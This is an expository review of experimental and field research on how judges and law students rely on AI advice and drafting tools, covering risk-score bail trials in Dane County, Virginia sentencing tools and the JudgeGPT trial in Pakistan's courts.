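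Other research has found a preference for humans. Watamura and colleagues cite an experiment on a robbery and homicide case in which participants listened to both experts and AI, but deferred more to the human experts when they wanted a heavier sentence. Taken together, these findings are weak grounds for assuming that people will be wary of advice simply because it comes from a machine.

### Law students with summaries and highlighting

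People's responses to a bare AI verdict provide little evidence of how they handle the text that drafting tools produce. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested two kinds of help with reading. In early 2022 they recruited 206 students from nine US law schools to read three complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, and answer questions about them.

One group of students got a one-sentence AI summary of the complaint. A second group got highlighting, which shaded each word of the complaint more darkly the more it had influenced the model's summary. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. All four groups could see the full complaint throughout.

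Students without AI took a little over 22 minutes on average. Those with only the highlighting took just under 16, about 30% less. The summary saved no time, and students given both tools were slower than those given only the highlighting. Accuracy was about the same in every group, at 85% to 88%. Students' opinions on whether the plaintiff should win did not shift, and the highlighting did not make them less likely to scroll to the end.

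The summary probably failed because it could not replace the document. One summary stated that the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt, but one question was which state the company had an address for legal papers in, so students had to go back to the complaint. A judge with a ten-page memo might not feel the need to go back, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer summaries.

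The study also did not measure deference to errors, because the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had each judged good enough to publish. This was true of 58 of the 100 complaints they had to choose from. Their registered plan did not include the timing comparisons. Two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, although a contract guaranteed the researchers' academic freedom.

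Nielsen and colleagues also describe experiments in which law students used large language models. In one, 59 students at the University of Minnesota completed four realistic drafting assignments, with and without a model. Using the model made them faster, sometimes much faster, and changed the quality of their work little or not at all. In an earlier experiment on exam questions, weaker students benefited more from using a model, and the researchers suspected that it might hurt the strongest students' performance.

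Courts would welcome the same speed at the same quality. But average quality can stay the same even when a few invented cases go unnoticed, and friction is meant to prevent those mistakes.

### Judging before or after wrong advice

Agudo and colleagues deliberately gave participants wrong advice and varied when participants saw it. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a program used in Catalonia to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see the program's rating first and then confirm or change it, so they never have to state a judgment of their own.

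The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain, only 12 of whom reported any work or study related to justice. They read three cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

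One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Participants could choose high, medium or low for their own judgment, and had the same options if they changed the AI's rating.

| Case with wrong advice, first experiment | Judged first (74 people) | Saw advice first (76 people) |
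|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 66% | 37% |
| Response to the advice was correct | 43% | 34% |
| Response to the advice was "medium" | 43% | 46% |
| Response to the advice agreed with the machine | 14% | 20% |

The first row compares people who had not yet seen the wrong advice with people who had, so it measures the harm the advice did rather than the effect of deciding first. The second row is a better test of the order, because by then both groups had seen the machine's rating. The people who judged first were ahead by nine percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among them, the number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32 once they saw the rating.

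Few participants adopted the machine's answer. There were only three options, so the 32 people in one group and 35 in the other who were neither right nor in agreement with the machine must have chosen "medium". Wrong advice mostly made people hedge. A criminal verdict has no middle option, so it is hard to say how this hesitation would affect one. In principle, a judge left in doubt should acquit, which would be the wrong outcome if the evidence pointed clearly to guilt.

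Withholding good advice also seemed to reduce accuracy. In the two cases where the machine was right, 63% of those who had already seen its rating judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided.

For their second, larger experiment, Agudo and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain. Participants read nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements so that the right answer was obvious, and asked participants to give their own judgment of guilt from 0 to 100.

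Wrong advice still had an effect. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the machine's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had seen it put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The advice weakened people's judgments by nine or ten points, but on average it did not reverse them. This time the order made no significant difference when the machine was right, which casts doubt on the apparent disadvantage of withholding good advice.

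Judging first again did not make people's final answers more accurate. After both groups had seen the wrong ratings, 31% of those who judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 30% of the others. About a fifth of the first group and a quarter of the second agreed with the AI at least once, but the difference was not significant. The drop in accuracy from people's first answers to their final ones is harder to measure here than in the first experiment, because they gave their own judgments on the 100-point scale but had only three options when they responded to the AI.

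This is a problem for decide-first ordering, which is supposed to make a judge reread the case file when the tool's answer differs from hers. In these experiments, the disagreement seems mainly to have made people less sure of a correct answer.

### What to do about the second look

The only friction in these experiments was that participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. They could then abandon a correct answer with a click or two. A court could make changing an initial answer harder, for example by requiring the judge to identify the evidence that changed her mind. Neither experiment tested this, and it would also slow her down when the advice was right.

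Agudo and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which the person decides, the AI gives a second opinion that flags possible mistakes, and an outside auditor or committee settles any disagreement. This resembles Birss's use of AI to check a finished judgment, but adds a third party. Agudo and colleagues did not test this arrangement either, and few courts have people to spare for such committees.

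Two older experiments gave more favorable results for having people decide before they see the AI's answer. In one, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and looked for a similar-tasting replacement with less. The researchers were testing cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick, intuitive judgment so that people think more analytically. Agudo and colleagues report that people who decided before seeing the AI's wrong answer did better and followed it less often than people who saw it first. No group that received wrong answers completely avoided automation bias.

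In Green and Chen's experiment on risk scores, participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's figure were the most accurate, ahead of people who saw the figure at the outset and people who never saw it.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Agudo and colleagues. So few participants in the Agudo study adopted the wrong advice in either order that the friction had little automation bias to remove. The study's final comparison also covered only cases in which the machine was wrong. In Green and Chen's experiment the algorithm was wrong only some of the time, so participants could also gain by moving towards good advice. Deciding before seeing the advice may well improve decisions on average and still fail when the machine is wrong, which is when a judge most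 needs the protection.

The experiments offer no direct evidence for forced transcription or an export block, because none of them had participants retype or rewrite a machine's text before using it. The closest is Liu's experiment with Chinese judges, but those judges composed their own reasons rather than copying out a draft.

### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Most participants who received machine advice in these experiments were not judges. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of lay people by citing earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. That may hold for a simple question about guilt, but it did not hold for reading legal documents. Nielsen and colleagues first tried their task on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, but stopped using them because their accuracy was so low, even when correct answers earned them more.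 The law students managed the same kind of task without much trouble. Lay people are therefore poor substitutes for judges in any test of whether friction helps someone find a legal error in a draft.

The cases in the Spanish experiments were also very short. Each had only five or seven statements, all pointing the same way, so participants had nothing to overlook and the experiments could measure commission errors but not omission errors. Agudo and colleagues deliberately chose clear evidence to test whether wrong advice would mislead people even when the answer was obvious. They think more ambiguous cases would probably have produced more agreement with the machine. If so, their figures underestimate agreement in contested trials, where the evidence conflicts and the judge may welcome help deciding.

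The invented system in Agudo and colleagues' experiments was wrong a third of the time, and the second experiment lasted only nine cases. A judge who uses a drafting tool for a year may see hundreds of good drafts before a bad one, which gives her far more reason to relax. Agudo and colleagues note that officials who use RisCanvi disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Some of the ratings those officials accepted were right, so the figure doesn't directly measure automation bias, but people in the laboratory disagreed with their system far more often.

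Text may influence judges differently from ratings, and the better evidence on text comes from working courts. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) found that Wikipedia articles law students had written about decided cases affected which precedents judges cited and how they worded their opinions.

Nobody in these experiments had to answer for the result. The law students received $20 however well they did, and no defendant went to prison because of a Japanese participant's answer. A judge signs her ruling, and an appeal court may overturn it. That accountability could make her check a machine's advice more carefully, but it could also make her reluctant to depart from the advice, in case a defendant she releases hurts someone and a newspaper finds out that the software had rated him as dangerous.

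## Court records and field trials of risk scores

A few researchers have studied how judges use risk scores in real bail decisions. The most rigorous study took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judicial officer called a commissioner holds a hearing soon after an arrest to decide on what terms the person can leave jail before trial. The commissioner saw a risk score at randomly chosen hearings, so researchers could compare decisions made with and without it.

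### The Dane County trial

The commissioner mainly chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. A defendant with a signature bond pays nothing up front and in practice goes home on a promise to return to court, while one with cash bail has to deposit the money first.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produced a printout that rated the defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flagged any elevated risk of violence. A second formula combined these ratings with the county's policies to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the commissioner was free to ignore the recommendation.

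*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county randomised the cases. A clerk numbered them in order of arrival. Staff calculated the score for every case, but the commissioner received the printout only if the case number was even. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year, keeping only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases.

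Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. The results therefore mostly reflect one man's decisions, even though the trial included many defendants. He typically spent three to seven minutes on each defendant and saw 20 to 40 in an afternoon, so he had good reason to welcome a faster way to decide.

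Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the decisions with the formula's recommendations, including the ones the commissioner never saw:

| First-year cases | Printout withheld (943) | Printout shown (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, though the formula recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
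| Cash bail, though the formula recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the commissioner the printout raised agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time even when the commissioner had not seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% as the rate at which judges followed the score when they had it, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table this is the rate without it. A high agreement rate is poor evidence of deference unless we know how often the judge would have agreed anyway.

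The commissioner granted 705 signature bonds in each group, so the printout did not make him more lenient or more severe overall, but it did change who received cash bail. The share of people given cash bail rose from 43% to 52% among those for whom the formula recommended it and fell from 15% to 11% among those for whom it recommended a signature bond. This helps explain why Imai and colleagues found little average effect on decisions.

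The full trial confirmed the shift towards the recommendations, which was modest but statistically significant (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference was in low cash bail ($500 or less), which 30% received with the printout and 19% without it.

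Greiner and colleagues also found in the first year's data that the type and amount of bail varied much less when the commissioner had the printout. The printout could have reduced this variation by anchoring his decisions, or by giving him sound guidance that helped him treat similar people alike.

### Whether the decisions improved

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of wrong decision: a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can't observe the second kind directly, because nobody knows what a person would have done under a different decision. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

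Randomisation still allows a comparison because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If more of these people received a signature bond in the first group than in the second, fewer of them in the first group must have received unnecessary cash bail.

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) in cases without the printout received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) in cases with it. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and did commit a new crime also fell slightly, from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both changes are in the right direction, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a slightly updated version of the data and found no statistically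 significant improvement.

In their final results, Danser and colleagues report a new crime in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. The printout also did not significantly change missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail before trial, or measures of racial fairness.

They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in this county, since defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also make little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a lenient bail decision but not under a stricter one. If that is right, even a commissioner who always followed very bad advice would barely have affected the crime figures, so the unchanged outcomes cannot show that the actual commissioner relied on the score to the right degree.

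Hanson thought the printout improved his decisions and called it the best tool he had. When a researcher asked him before any results were available, he said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on missed court dates, crime or jail time.

### The algorithm without the judge

Although no court let the PSA decide bail alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues used its recommendations for all 1,891 cases to estimate how it would have performed. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, more often than the commissioner, who imposed it in 25% of the cases he decided without the printout.

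The comparison yields only a range, because nobody observed how defendants would have behaved on a signature bond when the formula recommended one but the commissioner set cash bail. Even so, following the formula would clearly have led to unnecessary bail more often than the commissioner's decisions did, and to more mistakes overall about violent crime.

Whether the commissioner or the formula is better also depends on how bad each mistake is. The data favour the commissioner unless releasing someone who commits a violent crime is nearly three times as bad as setting bail unnecessarily. If it is at least that bad, as many people would say, the data are too uncertain to favour either.

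Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, a large language model, the facts that go into the PSA and asked it for a decision and an explanation. It too would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the commissioner did. Llama 3 is now old, and the researchers evaluated its yes-or-no answers rather than its explanations, so the test provides little evidence about drafting tools.

A better algorithm might make better bail decisions than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more complex model on bail cases. Judges in the data released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, the algorithm's release decisions could reduce crime (measured mainly as missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, and jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current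 charge was minor and to treat low-risk people with serious charges as dangerous.

These gains are simulated, and they depend on assumptions about how people in jail would have behaved if released. Still, together with the Dane County results, they suggest that the value of an override depends on both the algorithm and the judge.

### Good and bad overrides

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. The three then collected information from case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless, any aggravating circumstances and what a pretrial officer had recommended.

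The judges who outperformed the algorithm seemed to use this information well. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The underperforming judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of misconduct. With 62 judges, the evidence about what distinguishes the two groups is only suggestive.

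Friction that makes judges question the machine's advice would probably help those in the better group, but judges in the other group might use the extra time to find more reasons to worry about out-of-state addresses. The Dane County trial also gives no grounds for assuming that overrides are usually correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the commissioner was good at spotting the formula's mistakes, either when it recommended cash bail or when it didn't.

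In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk assessment at sentencing that was meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. An offender's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, and black offenders received longer sentences than the recommendations alone would explain.

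Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations, they would have imposed shorter sentences and sent fewer people to prison, and reoffending would have increased slightly. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The estimate could understate the increase in reoffending if judges had imprisoned people because of dangers the score missed.

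The influence of Virginia's recommendations also fell over time, whereas it would be expected to rise if judges gradually came to defer to the tool without thinking. The habituation that worries designers of review steps may therefore work differently with risk scores, because judges can also get into the habit of ignoring the scores.

### The wider record

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They rely heavily on the Dane County trial, which they describe as a null result. That is accurate for the outcomes, on which the trial found no significant effect, but not for the decisions, which moved towards the recommendations.

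Some other evidence in the review suggests larger effects. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. In a court that had been jailing 40% of defendants, this would mean a drop to about 30%. But Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead when other policies change too, as they did in Dane County. In the year before the trial began, the county changed its rules so that people who could not post bail had their first hearing after about 48 hours on average, down from more than 65. It later stopped requiring drug tests for every released defendant and began sending text messages to remind people of their court dates. Greiner and colleagues note that the faster hearings alone would almost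 certainly have reduced time in jail. Comparing the years before and after the PSA would have attributed some of that reduction to the algorithm.

### Could the trial itself have changed the judge?

Randomisation controls for these outside changes, but Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a trial's design can affect how strongly a judge responds to a score. A judge who sees the score in only half of cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently, yet most analyses assume that showing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others.

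In the simplest version of their model, the chance that she follows a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected is:

Responsiveness = baseline + sensitivity × share of past cases with a score

If the baseline is 20% and the sensitivity is 40 percentage points, a judge who sees the score in half of her cases during a trial would follow 40% of the recommendations she would otherwise have rejected. She would follow 60% if the court adopted the score for every case, so the trial would underestimate the effect of full adoption by a third.

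If a judge grows tired of high-risk warnings, a trial that shows her only half of them could exaggerate the effect of full adoption. A judge who sees the tool make mistakes may stop trusting it, and the trial's result then depends on how accurate the tool happened to be.

Raji and Liu assume these behaviours rather than observing them. In simulations with the Dane County data, changing how often each simulated judge saw the score changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The data contain only 154 cases involving non-white women, so the tenfold figure deserves some caution.

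Imai and colleagues tested whether the printout in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with a printout the same, so it could not detect an effect that depends on that share.

Hanson told the researchers that as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at partly guessing the score when he didn't have it. If he used those guesses, the cases with and without the score became more alike, and the trial underestimated the score's influence.

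One solution is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. This requires many judges, and Dane County had essentially one. Records from courts that have adopted a tool for all cases avoid the problem of judges seeing scores in only some of their cases. But Raji and Liu argue that researchers who study such records, including Alex Albright in a 2019 paper on bail in Kentucky, treat a judge's responsiveness to scores as a fixed trait.

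A trial of design friction would face the same difficulty. If a court made a judge retype the AI's text in only half of her cases, she might start reading more closely in the other half too, or become so annoyed that she stopped using the tool altogether.

### When departing takes the effort

Friction can also favour the machine. If a judge can follow a recommendation without comment but must explain any departure, following it is easier.

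Dane County had an informal version of this, though it mostly affected the lawyers. According to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner often encouraged them to refer to the printout or explain why they wanted something different. If a prosecutor's request didn't match the recommendation, the commissioner would ask why. The lawyers had usually received the printout only minutes earlier, so they sometimes struggled to answer. When nobody mentioned the printout, the staff member who had prepared the score often brought it up.

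This routine could affect bail because the commissioner ordinarily granted a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one. When the printout was available, the share of decisions that departed from the recommendation fell from 30.1% to 24.5%. Some of that drop may have come from prosecutors who wanted to avoid an awkward question, rather than from what the commissioner learned from the score. The trial cannot separate these effects because the printout and the questions came together.

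A formal rule requiring the judge herself to give reasons for departing from the tool's recommendation would have a stronger effect, but whether it favored leniency or severity would depend on the tool. In Dane County, 195 of the 284 departures made when the commissioner had no printout were more lenient than the formula, so such a rule would mostly have made it harder to release people without payment. In Virginia, following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment, so the rule would mostly have made it harder to send people to prison.

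Requiring judges to write down their reasons may help. A judge who had to write "lives in another state" as her reason for jailing someone might notice how weak it was. In Liu's experiment with Chinese judges, writing reasons before deciding seemed to reduce the influence of an irrelevant fact. But a rule that applies only to departures from the score makes a judge test only her own view, so she could accept a badly mistaken score without explanation.

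Requiring judges to give reasons whether they follow the score or depart from it would be more even-handed, but there isn't time for that in a seven-minute hearing. Judges might also respond with stock phrases. A court could instead require reasons for every decision to jail someone, whatever the tool recommends, so that the extra effort falls on jailing a defendant rather than on departing from the score.

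Fear of blame could have a similar effect to a reasons rule. Members of the public could watch the Dane County hearings through a window, and Hanson ordinarily mentioned the printout when he announced a decision. If he released someone who then committed a violent crime, the decision would be easier to defend if the printout had recommended release than if he had gone against it. This seems a plausible reason for a judge to defer, but the trial did not vary how public the score was, so its results don't show whether fear of blame changed any decisions. In Virginia, the recommendations lost influence despite any such protection.

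### From scores to drafts

The weak influence of risk scores does not show that judges will resist machine-written drafts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately exclude document drafting from their review, and risk scores and drafting tools differ in ways that affect how much a judge will rely on them.

The most important difference between a risk score and a draft is the effort it takes to disagree. A commissioner can ignore a score and announce a signature bond as quickly as cash bail, but a judge who disagrees with a ten-page draft has to rewrite it, perhaps including the reasoning that leads to the result. Accepting the draft saves her an afternoon. A drafting tool therefore discourages departures much as a penalty would, even if no rule requires her to explain them.

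Judges can easily neglect a risk score. At later bail reviews in Dane County, they could consult the PSA printout if it had been available at the first hearing, but few did. A judge who still has to write a ruling has much more reason to open a draft of it than these judges had to consult the printout.

Scores are also easier to distrust than drafts. Hanson paid little attention to the violence flag because its two levels seemed too coarse to separate defendants well. He also doubted the final recommendation, which he suspected was based more on a debate about community standards than on evidence. He could discount these parts and still use the record of missed court dates. A draft presents its sound and unsound parts in the same confident prose, so a judge may not find the weak sentence unless she checks its source.

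The Dane County researchers detected the risk score's influence by counting how often bail decisions matched a recommendation. That method would miss much of the influence of an AI-written draft ruling, which might leave the outcome unchanged but still affect which arguments the judge answers, which precedents she cites and how broadly she states the rule. Researchers would have to compare the text of the rulings to detect those effects.

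## The randomized trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan's courts

The first large trial of a drafting tool in working courts took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report building a chatbot called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts and randomly assigning which judges could use it and which were also trained to use it well. The trial included 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges. It mainly provides evidence about training, which courts could use instead of design friction or alongside it.

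Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The judges in the trial each decided about 115 cases a month with little research or drafting support, so they had good reason to want an AI assistant but little time to check its output.

### How JudgeGPT works

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are old by now, and looks up Pakistani law before it answers. When a judge types a question, the program:

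- chooses search terms and searches 129,235 documents, made up of 128,292 court rulings and 943 statutes;
- retrieves the ten passages whose keywords match best, each about two pages long;
- gives these passages to the model along with the question;
- displays an answer with footnotes that open the cited passages.

Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it receives. This should make invented precedents rarer, but a keyword search can miss a relevant ruling that uses different words, and the footnotes won't show that it was missed.

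The footnotes make checking easier, but Mehmood and colleagues describe no feature that makes it harder to adopt the text unchecked. JudgeGPT looks like an ordinary chatbot. They mention no limit on copying, no required review and no step at which the judge records her own view first. They forbade judges to share passwords, but only to keep the tool from judges who weren't supposed to have it. The trial therefore tests training with a tool that has almost no friction.

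### The three groups

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Access only | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and repeatedly checked its answers against the sources. The lectures presented editing and summarising as valuable, low-risk uses. They warned against asking it open questions of law not tied to a particular statute or precedent, because the model is especially likely to make things up when answering them. The Supreme Court of Pakistan has also told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references, in a ruling that IPRI (2025), a Pakistani think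 tank, dates to March 2025.

The generic course was equally long and covered legal search tools, machine learning and AI bias. It was sensible to give it to the other two groups, because otherwise any difference between groups might have come from the attention and prestige of a course. All participants could earn a certificate, and the researchers promised the top 1% a trip to a symposium in Zurich. Judges on an ordinary compulsory course would probably put in less effort.

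The access-only group may have encountered a little design friction. A plan the researchers registered in October 2024, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), included a warning about hallucinations in this group's version of JudgeGPT, but the published description of the trial does not mention it. If the warning did appear, the comparison with the trained group reflects the effects of both the course and the warning.

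The researchers also assigned judges to the groups in two separate rounds of randomization. In February 2024, they randomly split 979 volunteers into a group that started at once and a group that started in September. Under the plan in an April 2024 version of *Courts of Tomorrow*, 348 judges would have waited until November as a control group, but interest in the tool kept growing and the researchers changed the design. In October, they randomly divided 580 newer volunteers among the three groups in the table. Only 218 of the 1,197 trained judges were therefore randomized in the same round as the judges they are compared with.

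This matters because the early volunteers rated their legal research skills somewhat higher, at about 6.7 out of 10, compared with about 6.2 for the later ones. Across all the trained judges, the course and access raised the share who said they regularly used AI at work by about 13 percentage points. When Mehmood and colleagues counted only the 218 trained judges from the second draw, the increase was about 8 points and no longer statistically significant, though the smaller sample also made it harder to detect an effect.

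### How much judges used it

Training greatly increased use. Forty weeks after getting access, trained judges had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. The access-only judges had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50.

About 55% of the control judges, who had no access to JudgeGPT, said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore partly compares a court's own tool with AI tools that judges found themselves. Many judges would probably also have another AI tool to use if their court made the approved one tedious.

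Monthly active accounts on JudgeGPT peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 registered accounts. The records don't show whether judges who stopped using it gave up on AI or switched to newer chatbots.

### More cases resolved

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district rather than by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore worked out what share of each district's judges had taken the targeted course in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases that year than their earlier record would predict. The estimate from their fullest model is:

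Additional cases per year = 9,239 × share of the district's judges in the first trained group

In the median district, this share was about 20%, which gives 1,848 additional cases a year, or 6.3% of the 29,200 cases the average district resolved. Trained judges did not report working longer hours.

Several checks support the result. Districts with many and few trained judges looked similar beforehand, and the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. But the trial randomised judges, not districts, so the share of trained judges in a district also depended on how many had volunteered. Districts with more volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. Much was changing anyway, since courts nationwide closed about 50% more cases in 2024 than in 2023.

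The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a gain of about a third. Yet platform use averaged only about 27 prompts per account per month between March and August 2024, when nearly all the accounts belonged to the first trained group. Judges would have had to resolve more than one additional case for every prompt they typed. This could happen if they reused a template for many routine orders or passed what they learned to colleagues. When the researchers used the number of trained judges instead of their share, the effect was still positive, but with all the controls it was significant only at the 10% level.

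The 6.3% figure is also relative to an average raised by a few very large districts. The median district resolved about 11,700 cases a year, so an additional 1,848 would be a 16% increase.

The figures also do not show how many cases judges would have resolved with JudgeGPT but no targeted training, because the court records end in December 2024 and the access-only group did not start until February 2025. Judges used the tool much less without training, but The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* goes too far in reporting that most of the gains disappear without it.

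Mehmood and colleagues also estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. They assume that eight judges with the tool could replace ten without it, and they include the cost of computing but not of the staff who built and maintained the system. Even if the true saving is much smaller, a court with a severe backlog will be reluctant to give up the time the tool saves by adding a slow review to every draft.

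### Appeals and the quality of rulings

The appeal rate is one indication of whether faster decisions were also worse. It did not rise with the share of trained judges. It may have fallen, by less than 1% from an average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, but this decline was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections.

These were appeals to other judges within the trial-court system. The researchers expect to wait years before they can study reversals by higher courts. Appeals are also a weak test for machine errors, especially omissions, because the losing side has to notice the mistake and have the money to challenge it.

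Mehmood and colleagues therefore looked at the rulings themselves. Pakistan's trial courts do not systematically digitise their judgments, so the researchers collected roughly 4,000 from the participants as part of the coursework. Judges who had just spent three weeks learning to check citations may have submitted their most careful work rather than typical rulings. The main tests also cover only 191 to 259 judges.

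A detection program called Pangram classified about 15% of the control judges' text as AI-generated. The estimate was 8.5 percentage points higher for trained judges and 28 points higher for access-only judges, but the second figure has such a large margin of error that the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. If the difference were real, judges without targeted training would be using JudgeGPT far less than trained judges but putting more AI-generated text into their rulings, which an export restriction is meant to prevent.

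The researchers had GPT-5-mini, a more recent OpenAI model, compare the clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality of rulings that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for control judges. The gap was statistically significant only at the 10% level. A more cautious test, which considered both groups with access together, could not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect on quality or on the amount of machine-written text.

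The control judges scored below 50%, which is odd because they should have been about as likely to improve as to get worse. The choice of rulings to submit, or something else unrelated to JudgeGPT, may have affected the scores.

According to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), having legal experts evaluate large numbers of judgments was infeasible. Two Pakistani lawyers checked the GPT grader by comparing the same 90 pairs of rulings, without knowing who had written them or which came first. Excluding ties, the lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with GPT 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When both lawyers preferred the same ruling, GPT agreed in 76% of cases. GPT therefore predicted a lawyer's preference about as well as another lawyer did.

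This check is more reassuring about style than about errors. The lawyers and GPT compared two finished texts, and the description of their task does not include reading the case file or looking up the citations. A ruling that leaves out the losing side's best argument may well read better than one that struggles to answer it.

In the group given AI access without training, the estimated effect on the quality of rulings was positive and larger than in the trained group, though extremely uncertain. The results therefore do not support the warning in the paper's appendix that access without training may make rulings worse.

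### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The chat logs come closer to showing whether judges handed decisions over to the tool. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort conversations by what the judge wanted. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided what to say and wanted the tool to write, edit or format the text.

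About another fifth were what the researchers call substantive delegation, in which the judge asked the tool to decide the case, supply the reasoning or write the ruling with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked what the outcome should be. Another asked whether an accused smuggler was entitled to bail.

Training led judges to use the assistant more for editing and summarising and less for open legal questions, as the course had recommended. It also increased the share of requests in which the judge had already decided the substance. The researchers take this as a sign that judges kept control of the decision, but they do not claim that training reduced delegation.

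Even if training reduced the share of requests that delegated a decision, the number of such requests could still have gone up. Suppose access-only judges wrote 50 prompts each and delegated a decision in 25% of them, while trained judges wrote 200 each and delegated in 10%. The trained judges would have delegated 20 times each, compared with an average of 12.5 times for the others.

Settled requests also include some that should worry a court. One example the researchers gave the language model was "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." The judge has decided, but the AI assistant may still write the reasons, and delegating the reasons reinforced bias in Liu's experiment.

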